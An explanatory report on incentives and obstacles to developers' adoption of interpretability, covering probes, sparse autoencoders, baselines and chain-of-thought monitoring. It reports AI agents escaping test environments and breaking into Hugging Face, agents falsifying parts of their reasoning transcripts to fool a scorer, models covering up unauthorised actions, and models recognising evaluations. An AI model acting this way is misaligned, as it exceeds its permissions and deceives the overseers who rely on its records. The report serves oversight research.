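# Getting leading AI developers to use interpretability: incentives, obstacles and levers

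## What adoption means and why safety depends on it

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained AI model. The models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, which are very large calculations whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training process, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the model's outputs score well. The engineers who run this process therefore don't know how the resulting model works. When a user types a question, the network turns the text into numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation, each of which produces new numbers. These intermediate numbers are called activations, and much of interpretability consists of trying to read them. Researchers often call interpretability "transparency", a term that in this context doesn't refer to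 how open a company is with the public.

Researchers hope that examining a model's internals will catch problems that its answers don't reveal. But a method that works in a paper won't catch those problems in the strongest models until the companies that train them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, use it. A university group can show that a method works on a model anyone can download, but outsiders mostly can't apply it to the most capable models. Those models run on their developers' servers, and reading their activations requires the developer's permission.

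In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2022) counted developers' cooperation among the things humanity would probably need. His main argument was that if developers can watch a model's internal structure change during training, they can notice mistakes and correct them. If they can't, they have to get that structure right on the first try, and he was very sceptical that people get almost anything right on the first try. Even with good tools, somebody would have to convince "leading actors" to use them, and developers would need a clear idea of what kind of model they were aiming for, so that they could use the tools to enforce it.

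Of these conditions, Hubinger called transparency itself the "least replaceable" and the "least likely to be solved by default". He therefore expected the science to be the bottleneck and worried less about persuading developers. He offered this as a feeling, without much argument, and wrote it when there was little to adopt. Developers now have some tools that are good enough for some jobs, so whether they use them has become a practical question.

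### Black-box and white-box methods

A black-box method uses only a model's inputs and outputs, including the chain of thought, which is the reasoning that many current models write before they answer. A white-box method reads the model's internals. Probes are the simplest example. To build a probe, researchers collect texts with and without some property (harmful and harmless requests, say), record the activations each text produces, and train a small classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. They can then run the classifier on new requests as the model processes them.

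*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) divides access more finely, because its subject is what an outside auditor gets to see. Between black-box and white-box access are degrees of grey-box access, where the auditor sees some internal information, such as the probabilities from which the model draws its next word. Full white-box access covers weights, activations and the freedom to train the model further. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, source code, training data and the results of the company's own tests. Under this scheme, an auditor has enough access for interpretability work if they can run any analysis on the model, even if they can't copy it.

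Casper and colleagues argue against relying on black-box tests alone. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so testers pick the ones they think relevant, and their choice influences the result. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw. Casper and colleagues compare this to judging software without reading its source code.

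*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, argues that black-box access is the minimum an auditor must have, partly because the results show how the system would behave in practice. A reading of activations is only indirect evidence about behaviour, because somebody still has to show that the internal pattern is related to what the model does. The two papers don't really contradict each other, since black-box access can be necessary and still insufficient.

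Black-box methods may also be getting weaker. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team worries about monitorability, the extent to which a monitor can detect problems from what it can read. The more work a model does without writing it down, the less a monitor can learn from its written reasoning. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps, and OpenAI reported that a monitor can learn less from GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning than from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings come from the developers themselves and show only a partial decline, but they are still a reason to have white-box tools in place before anyone depends on them.

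### Three routes to a transparent model

Hubinger distinguished three ways to get a model that people can understand, first in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) and again in his 2022 essay. A developer would have to do very different things for each.

The least intrusive route is inspection, which means training the model as usual and then examining it. *Transparency Trichotomy*, an essay that compares the three routes, gives the example of researchers who examined the first layer of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and judged that 28 of its 64 features were Gabor filters, which respond to stripes and edges at a particular angle. The researchers had to judge each feature themselves, so the labour grows with the size of the model unless somebody automates it.

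Developers can also train for transparency by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the model for being easier to understand. This scales better because it is automated. But training will exploit any flaw in how this is measured, so the model may only appear easier to understand.

The developer can instead choose an architecture that is readable from the start, such as a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a branching series of simple questions. A tree is easy to follow with five variables but not with five million, and *Transparency Trichotomy* concluded that no transparent architecture at the time could compete with ordinary neural networks.

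In 2019 Hubinger thought that some combination of all three would probably be necessary, and that the result would have to scale to larger models to stay competitive. By 2022 he had mostly set architecture aside because he didn't expect it to go far enough. It is also the hardest of the three to get developers to adopt, because they would have to rebuild the product and might end up with a worse one. Inspection takes staff time and computing power but doesn't change the product.

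A reader's comment on *Transparency Trichotomy* objected that, for all three of its routes to understanding a model, nobody can say what that understanding would have to consist of to rule out bad behaviour. A researcher may correctly identify many individual filters without noticing that together they carry out a search. The essay's author largely agreed, but defended the three-way division as a framing that helps researchers decide what sort of understanding to look for.

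A distinction in Hubinger's 2022 essay makes the objection more precise. Best-case transparency means picking some part of a model and explaining what it does. Worst-case transparency means answering a question about the whole model, such as whether it contains a dangerous aim anywhere. Hubinger regards alignment, the task of making a model's aims match what its developers intend, as mainly a worst-case problem, because knowing that one part is safe gives little reassurance about the whole. "The tool works" can therefore mean more than one thing. A probe that flags most harmful requests works for that job, even though it doesn't show what else the model might do.

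### Where developers can use the tools, and how seriously

A developer can apply interpretability at three points: during training, in an audit before release, and on a live product, where a monitor checks users' requests and the model's answers.

Two of these ideas are old. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* is Hubinger's 2019 interpretation of what Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, hoped to get from the research. The first benefit was audits, which Olah called a "mulligan", after the free second shot in golf. Developers would examine a model before deployment, and if it had learned the wrong thing, they would throw it out and try again. Hubinger adds that this works as long as the model isn't actively deceiving the tools. Second, Olah hoped engineers would come to design models deliberately instead of by trial and error. Third, he wanted to give models feedback during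 training on how they reached an answer, much as teachers ask students to show their work. This requires tools that still work when their output is used in training. The fourth benefit was an AI that people would use only by looking inside it to learn what it knows. Olah's four benefits don't include monitoring a live product for misuse.

Whichever point a developer chooses, "we use interpretability" can describe quite different levels of commitment.

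At the lowest level, the company pays people to do the research. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both have interpretability teams, and both have moved towards practical work. Lindsey describes a shift at Anthropic from the long-term goal of fully understanding how networks function to projects that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar shift at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on problems that must be solved for advanced AI to go well. None of this is adoption yet, because a paper written inside a developer protects users no more than one written at a university. It does help, though, that the people who understand the tool work in the same company as the people who train the model.

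The next step is a trial on a real model. Developers publish a system card with a new model to report its abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes how the company "experimented with interpretability methods" in its alignment assessment, which investigated whether the model had unwanted aims or habits. Anthropic's report on the risk from misaligned models also lists "exploratory" interpretability investigations among its evidence that a model could not have undermined that assessment. This wording suggests that the findings contributed to Anthropic's conclusions, but that the conclusions did not depend much on them.

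Outsiders can take part at this level too. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let researchers from the interpretability company Goodfire analyse its models during training runs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own staff, though Goodfire will publish its findings.

Another kind of adoption is routine use, where the tool runs every time without anyone having to switch it on. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes such a system in late 2026. OpenAI monitors all of its frontier reinforcement learning runs (the stage of training in which a model tries out tasks and the developer's software rewards success), along with its evaluations and the internal use of Codex, its coding tool. Probes first check the model's activations. Other models then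 examine its reasoning and tool use, and AI agents can review the full record and decide whether a person needs to step in. In September, a model in training exploited a misconfigured network setting to reach the live internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

The most serious commitment a developer can make is to let an interpretability result stop or change a release. It helps to decide beforehand what reading would count as a failure, and the person who sees the reading needs the authority to act on it. OpenAI's alerts partly meet this standard, since responders can intervene during a run. But the account credits the September catch to the whole system, so it is hard to know how much the probes contributed. A probe that only selects what another model should read is useful, but it has far less influence over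 a launch than a probe that can delay one.

### The chain of conditions

For interpretability to prevent some harm, then, several things have to go right in a row. The tool has to work, the developer has to use it, and the result has to change what the developer does. In terms of probability:

P(it helps) = P(the tool works) × P(the developer uses it, if it works) × P(the result changes a decision, if the developer uses it)

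Just to throw some invented numbers at this, suppose the three probabilities are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5:

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15

Each of the three steps has at least a 50% chance of succeeding, but the chance that all three succeed is only 15%. If the science were certain to succeed, the overall chance would rise to 30%, and further research could not raise it more while the other two probabilities stayed the same. If only adoption were certain, the overall chance would be 25%.

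Hubinger's 2022 view amounts to saying that the first number is much smaller than the others. If it is 0.1, the chain comes to 0.03, and perfect adoption would raise that only to 0.05. If the tools are this weak, the priority is to improve them, but if they already do a decent job at some task, the other two links deserve more attention. Which of these is true may well differ between a probe for harmful requests and a search for hidden aims.

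Interpretability improves safety only if developers act on what it finds. Hubinger notes that transparency would not be helpful if it revealed humanity's odds but gave no means of changing them. It also doesn't help if a company sees a worrying result a week before launch and launches anyway. Even a company that wants to act may not know how, because finding a fault and fixing it are separate problems. In Hubinger's example, a developer happens to spot deception in a model and changes the training to remove it. With today's sort of tool, the developer would have no reason to believe that the deception was gone rather than just harder to see.

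The formula also leaves out a way adoption can do harm. A developer may use a tool that does not work, find no problems, and release a model it would otherwise have held back.

### Why every leading developer counts

There are several leading AI developers, not just the one considered so far, and they are close together. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes only a few months often separate the leading American companies, with Chinese models generally 6 to 12 months behind.

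Suppose that there are four leading developers and that each adopts some safeguard with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others. The probability that all four do so is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

which is worse than even, although each company is very likely to adopt. To be 90% sure of all four, one would need a probability of about 0.97 for each. The chance that at least one of them adopts, on the other hand, is 99.8%.

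Treating these decisions as independent is a simplification, because developers read the same papers, hire each other's staff and answer to some of the same governments. If they all made the same decision, the chance of full adoption would be 0.8, the same as for any one of them. If one company's caution tempted a rival to skip the safeguard and get ahead, the chance could be lower than 0.41, and as low as 0.2. This is one reason to care about measures that bind every developer at once, since they affect how the decisions depend on each other as well as each decision separately.

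Whether all four have to adopt depends on the kind of harm. If a single badly behaved model can do damage far beyond its developer's own customers, the least careful developer sets the level of risk. A modest example came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models. No monitor at Anthropic or Google could have prevented that. When OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system, the system raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. For a catastrophe that one model could cause on its own, all four developers need to adopt, so the relevant figure is closer to 0.41 than to 0.8.

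For more ordinary harms, adoption by one developer helps immediately. A company that catches dangerous requests to its own product protects people from misuse of that product, even if a determined user can try a competitor's. If it publishes what the tool costs and how often it raises false alarms, it can also make other developers more likely to adopt the tool.

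## Whether interpretability tells developers more than simpler methods do

Developers can already find and fix problems in a model without looking at its activations. To find misbehaviour, they can test the model, watch what it does with real users, or read its chain of thought. To change its behaviour, they can reword its instructions (prompting) or train it a little more on examples of better behaviour (fine-tuning). An interpretability tool is therefore worth adopting only if it shows developers something these methods miss, or does the same job with fewer resources. Researchers call the simpler method in such a comparison a baseline.

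OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives an idea of how much a company can learn from its models' behaviour. OpenAI keeps fixed sets of test tasks for failures it already knows about, such as agents getting around an explicit denial. It also observes models in training and deployment, and uses AI agents to try to provoke misbehaviour. One weakness of the tests is that a model may recognise them. In one study, models that did a lot of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about what a test checks for) respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. This surprised OpenAI, since one would expect a model to behave better when it knows it is being watched. But models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in production, so the test was still good for comparing models. Interpretability tools need specialists, so it is hard to make the case for them when a simpler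 test, even a flawed one, already ranks models in roughly the right order.

Interpretability had sceptics before there were many direct comparisons with simpler methods. In the 2023 essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, the AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie reviewed the ways researchers expected interpretability to make AI safer and found most of them unconvincing. To choose a tool, a developer needs to see it tested against a simpler method on the same task, even if the field is still young. From 2025, several groups ran such tests on sparse autoencoders, the most popular interpretability tool of the time.

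### How a sparse autoencoder works

The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its work, describes how networks often seem to pack many unrelated concepts into one neuron (neurons are the individual units whose values make up the activations). This makes it hard to read a network by noting what makes each neuron active. Combinations of neurons may represent the concepts instead. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". A network with tens of thousands of neurons could represent millions of concepts this way.

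A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that tries to recover the concepts from the combinations. Researchers run the model they want to study on a large amount of text, record its activations, and train the SAE on the recordings. Call one recorded activation *x*, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. A basic SAE does two calculations:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

The first calculation turns *x* into a much longer list, *f*. ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so many entries of *f* can be exactly zero. Each entry says how strongly one "feature" is present. The second calculation uses the features to rebuild the original activation as well as it can, and *x̂* is the result. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make this quantity small:

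‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (the sum of the entries of f)

The first term is large when the SAE rebuilds the activation badly. The second is large when the SAE uses many features at once, and λ sets the weight of this term. Researchers also fix the length of each column of V, because otherwise training could make *f* tiny and V huge without making the SAE any sparser. If all goes well, the SAE rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features out of many, for instance 4.1 times feature 812 plus 2.3 times feature 9,055.

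The SAE learns its features without labels. Researchers, or another language model, label each feature afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is strongest. If the texts for feature 812 are all about bread, they label it "bread". To check the label, researchers can steer the model by adding the feature's column of V to the activations while the model is writing, then see whether it starts to write about bread.

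SAEs are attractive because they might turn up a concept that nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe can only find a property for which somebody has collected examples. Some researchers hoped for a complete list of what a model represents, which they could search for anything dangerous. Such a list would have been a route to what Hubinger calls worst-case transparency.

Training rewards an SAE for rebuilding activations from few features, but doesn't check that the model uses those features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, describes a test on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four SAE designs accounted for around 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. This is possible in the same way that you could locate every address in a town by its distances to the northeast and northwest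 without learning that the streets run north and east.

### Comparisons with simple baselines

*AxBench* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes a test of steering, in which the aim is to get a model to work a given concept, such as cake, into its answers. With an SAE, a researcher finds the cake feature and turns it up while the model responds to an instruction. Another language model then judges the response. A language model also writes the benchmark's example texts, either answering an instruction plainly or working the concept in, "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent".

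The baselines include fine-tuning the model and prompting it to mention cake. As *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the findings, prompting and fine-tuning often gave better results than the interpretability methods, and SAEs did poorly.

Steering results matter even though developers don't need an SAE to make a model talk about a given topic, because researchers also use steering to check what a feature does. If they amplify a feature labelled "deception" and the model behaves as before, they have less reason to trust that label when the feature activates in an audit.

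More than a year later, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that *AxBench* had underestimated SAEs. They chose and named features using a supervised procedure, which relies on labelled examples. With it, SAEs performed nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. They also found that the parts of their procedure based on interpretability alone picked features that, to a surprising degree, caused what their labels described. So some of the early failure probably came from picking the wrong features rather than from SAEs having no good ones. Still, nearly matching LoRA gives developers little reason to switch to SAEs, and needing labelled examples removes part of SAEs' appeal.

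Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried a task closer to a developer's needs, detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, including disguised requests. In a 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals later, they should make something new possible today.

Some of the harmful requests came with a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick a model into complying, for example by asking it to play a character. The team also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as ones that asked only how many words a dangerous request contained. The training set had 4,046 examples. The hardest test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with two jailbreaks and two ways of making harmless prompts look harmful that the team had kept out of training. A monitor in a real product faces much the same problem, because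 users keep inventing new ways to trick the model.

The team thought that probes using SAE features might cope better with new prompts. An ordinary probe can use every number in an activation, so it may learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. In the team's data, for instance, prompts from one source were more likely to end in brackets. A probe that can use only a few SAE features should be less likely to learn such differences.

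Ordinary probes turned out to generalize better than SAE probes, and were nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar examples. Probes that used a single SAE feature couldn't even fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features did well on prompts like those they had trained on, but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Further training the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

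One extra experiment helps explain the failure. The team trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstruction, *x̂*, instead of the original activation, *x*. These probes also did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests the reconstruction had lost some of the information needed to recognise harmful intent.

SAEs did help in one way, by leading Smith and colleagues to the brackets and other formatting quirks, which they then removed from the data. They admit that this slightly biases the comparison against SAEs, because the ordinary probes might have learned the quirks if they had stayed in the data. However, they think they could plausibly have found the quirks another way, given more time.

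Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, that SAEs at first looked promising for spotting accidental patterns and poor-quality data, but that simple methods without SAEs achieved similar results. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they write that promising results repeatedly "tricked" them, and that the improvement disappeared each time they looked hard for a strong baseline. They add that they had really wanted SAEs to win. Older success stories should be treated with caution too, since *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* points out that several of them looked at a single example and varied in how rigorously they chose their baselines.

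### What the negative results are evidence of

After these experiments, the DeepMind team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. It still expected SAEs to be useful for working out why a model does something strange, but it no longer expected them to transform the field, and it suspected that the field had invested too much in them.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought the harmful-request experiment was a poor test of SAEs. In an exchange with the DeepMind researchers, he argued that even a perfect SAE, one that split activations into clear concepts with nothing missing, might not have beaten an ordinary probe. He thought the experiment really tested whether a classifier works better on new examples if it depends on only a few concepts. He saw no strong reason to have expected that, so he thought the negative result was weak evidence about SAEs in particular.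 Another commenter added that an ordinary probe is "in some sense the optimal tool for the job" when researchers already know which concept they want and have clean examples of it.

One of the DeepMind researchers replied that this experiment was only one of the reasons the team had changed its mind. He said that several attempts at useful tasks had failed, SAEs had many technical problems, and the few successes seemed contrived. He argued that if SAEs were so good, it shouldn't be this hard to find a good use for them. He added that a slightly worse result would have been fine, but a large gap suggested that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

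Both can be right, because they address different questions. The experiment shows fairly clearly that a developer who wants to block harmful requests should use the ordinary probe. It doesn't show whether SAEs would help someone who has no examples of what they are looking for, which is the situation Marks cares about most. Suppose a model gives a correct answer that its user already believes. It may have done so because it represents the answer as true, or because it predicts that the user will accept it. The output is the same either way, and it may be hard to collect data that separates the two. Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in overseeing a model's thinking in such cases, and puts only about 35% of it in discovering problems that nobody anticipated.

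Marks's own example shows how hard it is to stay ahead of simple methods. He and his co-workers wanted to stop a classifier from using gender when it guessed people's professions from their biographies. They did this by switching off the SAE features related to gender, without any labelled data that isolated gender. Deleting the gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks conceded that the task was easier than he had thought and said he was less confident that the method would work on harder ones, but he still argued that interpretability could solve problems of this kind when almost no other technique could. Another participant asked whether the problem would arise in practice, since a developer could put the same effort into creating the missing data. That seems to me the right question to focus on, and nobody has run the experiment that would answer it.

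### Why so little of the research reached developers

Orgad and her colleagues ask why a large field has had so little practical effect. They call interpretability work "actionable" if it leads someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, for a purpose outside interpretability. This is close to the last link in the chain from tool to safety, where a result has to change what a developer does. How actionable the work is depends partly on how precisely it spells out the action, and "could inform safety research" is vague. It also depends on how well someone has tested that the action helps.

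Orgad and colleagues attribute part of the problem to what researchers are rewarded for. Reviewers may accept a paper on a new method with no application but dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". In most of machine learning, a new method has to improve the score on an established benchmark, but interpretability has few agreed benchmarks, so weak methods can last longer.

Interpretability experiments are often too simple. Many study how a small model predicts a single token (a word or part of a word), while real products generate whole answers. Many also lack a proper comparison with other approaches. Even when a method works, users need a deep understanding of the model's internals and knowledge of specialised software, so people outside the field rarely use it when something simpler is available.

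Another barrier is that outsiders lack access to the strongest models. Leading developers therefore get little outside evidence on whether a method that works on a small open model also works on a large one, and have to find out for themselves.

As evidence for their diagnosis, Orgad and colleagues looked at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability. For 21.8% of the submitted papers, at least one reviewer flagged the work as insufficiently actionable. The share in the whole field could well be higher, since people who submit to a workshop on practical use presumably care about it more than most. On the other hand, a single critical reviewer was enough for a paper to count. Orgad and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that other scientists cite interpretability papers mostly for their ideas and seldom credit them with changing how anyone trains or evaluates a model.

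They offer researchers a checklist:

1. Define a specific problem that the work should eventually help to solve.
2. Identify the audience, such as developers, practitioners or policymakers.
3. Say which decisions or interventions the findings make possible.
4. Carry out the proposed action and show its effects.
5. Test it on large models and realistic data.
6. Judge success by whether the method beats standard baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning, works across different settings, has its intended effect without damaging other abilities, and gives explanations that the audience can use.

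The DeepMind experiment on harmful requests does well on most of this list. It had a specific problem, a plausible user and a fair baseline, and SAEs failed only at the last step. This result makes it hard to fully accept Orgad and colleagues' claim that the field mainly lacks evaluation criteria rather than new methods. Better criteria would have shown earlier that SAEs were poorly suited to this job, and saved people a lot of work, but would not have made SAEs any better at it.

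Orgad and colleagues think interpretability has advantages that simpler methods can't match. A behavioural test can detect a failure without explaining its cause, and knowing the cause helps a developer choose which fixes to try. They also doubt that black-box tests alone could find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently. For now, these are mostly reasons to expect interpretability to be useful. They say that one of the most attractive possibilities, repairing the faulty part of a model without retraining the rest, is not yet fully practical.

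### How Google DeepMind and Anthropic changed direction

Disappointing results with SAEs led the DeepMind team to change its general approach. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) recommends that researchers choose a "proxy task", a measurable task that stands in for a problem they care about, and try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading the chain of thought. They should design something more complicated only if those fail. The paper says researchers may still follow their curiosity, but should set a time limit and then use a proxy task to check whether they have found anything.

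Neel Nanda, who leads the team, says in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that in one project the elaborate methods were useless, but subtracting the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts worked. He also says he didn't learn much from the first half of 2024, which the team spent improving SAEs' scores without knowing whether the scores mattered. He told Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that the most ambitious version of interpretability was probably dead, because he no longer saw a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking.

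One commenter on the DeepMind essay objected to the new approach, arguing that people can almost never say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and cited Newton and Darwin as examples. The forum post *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability has overhead that black-box methods don't, so judging both by the same results favours methods that improve a metric over methods that produce understanding. That is a fair concern for someone who funds research, but it matters less to a developer who has a model to release next month and needs to know which monitor to run.

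Some evidence also suggests that the ambitious version of interpretability may still be achievable. In 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that neurons are much easier to understand than researchers had believed. From preliminary checks of one open model, Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of what he calls "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. If he is right, part of the problem that SAEs were meant to solve didn't exist. *I Can See Everything*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, collects the reactions. Some people compared the work with the great papers of the field, while some interpretability researchers called it fine. Mowshowitz considers it good work but doesn't think it shows that anyone will soon solve interpretability. A developer would also want to see the neuron labels compared with a baseline on some practical task.

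Anthropic's team also changed course, but for somewhat different reasons. In the update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey emphasises a growing need for answers more than disappointing tools. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up having done things they weren't allowed to do. When Anthropic investigates such a case, a lot depends on what the model was "thinking" at the time and what in the situation prompted it to act. The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also does basic research on how models think and generalise.

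Anthropic hasn't given up on SAEs either. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026) still calls them a valuable tool, in a note on a new variant. Anthropic also has newer tools, including one that translates activations into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents equipped with this tool beat baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. So the results on SAEs shouldn't be generalized to every white-box method. Ordinary probes are also white-box tools, and they performed best in DeepMind's experiment. Marks would not count this as a success for interpretability, because a probe that only sorts requests doesn't explain anything. The distinction matters for deciding what research to fund, but a developer who installs the probe still has to build a system that reads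 activations.

### The chain of thought as a cheap substitute

The most convenient baseline for finding out why a model did something is to read its reasoning. The text is in ordinary language, so a developer can have another language model check it for anything suspicious. The developer doesn't have to collect examples for a probe or label thousands of features, and can ask that model to look for any misbehaviour that can be described in words.

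The Hugging Face break-in, one of the most serious AI incidents of the year, could be investigated at length without interpretability. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI after the incident and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and from the message board the agents had used. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a blog post on the investigation, the words "activation" and "interpretability" don't appear in METR's 91-page report. The post also quotes OpenAI's claim that chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the agents early, had it been running.

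The investigators may have had little choice. OpenAI told METR that even its own researchers could no longer query the main model involved. The available tools might not have helped anyway. The DeepMind team had written in late 2025 that most existing techniques work poorly on large models that act as agents and reason at length, which fairly describes this case.

However, the transcripts weren't entirely trustworthy. The agents believed that a scorer would read them, and extensively researched how to fake, edit or delete them. Henry reports that METR found agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All these changes were small, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed more skillful ones.

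The chain of thought can become less useful if transcripts are falsified or if the model needs it less. The findings Lindsey cites on Claude Mythos 5.2's silent problem-solving and GPT-6 Astra's less monitorable reasoning suggest that models are coming to need it less.

A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write out its dangerous planning, since long and complicated tasks may require written steps. A monitor that has become less effective may still catch most problems. One company measured an ability and the other measured how useful a text was to a monitor, so the results don't show whose model is easier to monitor. Neither finding shows that a white-box tool would detect what the text no longer reveals.

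They do change the comparison, though, and some invented numbers make it clear how. Suppose a chain-of-thought monitor catches 90% of serious problems and a probe catches 60%. On its own, the probe looks like the worse product. If the two miss problems independently of each other, running both leaves

0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04

or 4% of problems undetected, instead of 10%. The probe adds 6 percentage points. Now suppose the next model writes down less of its reasoning, and the monitor catches only 70%. Running both leaves

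0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12

or 12% undetected, instead of 30%. The same probe now adds 18 points, three times as much as before, although it hasn't improved at all.

Independence is a generous assumption, because the probe may catch only problems that the model also writes about. It would then add nothing in the first case and perhaps little in the second. A developer therefore can't use a probe's overall score to judge how much it adds. The developer needs to test the probe on problems that the chain-of-thought monitor misses, which are hard to collect because the monitor didn't find them.

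DeepMind's rule is to start with the simplest method and move on to more complicated ones when it fails, so the rule doesn't count against interpretability. In the 2025 exchange with Marks, one of the DeepMind researchers said that black-box methods could answer many questions about why a model does something, but that he kept working on interpretability because this might not remain true.

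## Probes in deployed products: a technique adopted because it is cheap

In 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI described using probes to guard models their customers use. This is the clearest case so far of developers adopting an interpretability technique. The companies already wanted to stop certain requests, such as those for help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, and Anthropic was already paying for other language models to check its users' conversations. A probe can do much of that checking at a tiny fraction of the price, and the developer doesn't have to change the guarded model.

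### How a probe reaches a decision

A model already computes activations for every token to write an answer, so a probe adds only the small calculation that turns those activations into a score.

The simplest kind is a linear probe, which has one weight for each number in an activation. If *x* is the activation at some token and *w* is the list of weights, the token's score is

w · x

which means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose there were only three, (0.2, 1.5, −0.7), with weights (0.5, 2, 1). The score would be 0.1 + 3 − 0.7 = 2.4. Training sets the weights so that harmful examples tend to score high and harmless ones low.

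A request has many tokens, so the developer also needs a way to combine their scores, and the obvious one is to average them. Finally, the developer compares the combined score with a threshold. If the score is higher, the product can refuse, stop an answer partway through, or send the exchange to a checker that uses more compute. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent users.

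### Google's problem with long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Such requests are hard to identify because attackers, defenders and students ask about many of the same things. The tests therefore included harmless questions that looked suspicious, such as how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax had worked.

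The team trained its probes mostly on short prompts, but people also give Gemini whole codebases. A linear probe that averaged its scores missed 99.13% of attacks inside very long prompts.

A calculation with invented scores shows why. Suppose that a harmful request is 50 tokens long and each token scores 4. On its own, the request has an average of 4. Now suppose it arrives with 899,950 tokens of ordinary code that score −1 each:

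(50 × 4 − 899,950 × 1) / 900,000 ≈ −1.0

The harmful part has almost no effect on the average. An attention probe, which learns to weight some tokens more than others, did little better and missed 87.88% of the long attacks. Even if each ordinary token gets little weight, the weights of hundreds of thousands of them add up.

To solve this, the team selected a design that takes a weighted average over each stretch of 10 tokens and uses the highest result as the prompt's score, instead of averaging over the whole prompt. In the example above, that score is 4 however much code surrounds the request.

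Taking the highest score creates the opposite problem, since a long text offers more chances for a false alarm. If each separate stretch of 10 harmless tokens had a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would trigger a false alarm about 0.01% of the time. For 900,000 tokens the figure would be 8.6%. This risk was real: one of the team's new designs missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82.14% of the harmless long prompts. The selected design managed a better balance, as the results from Kramár and colleagues show:

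| Method | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Weighted error over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Selected probe, highest 10-token stretch | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe with long training texts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as classifier | 55.41% | 0.2% | 3.71% |
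| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

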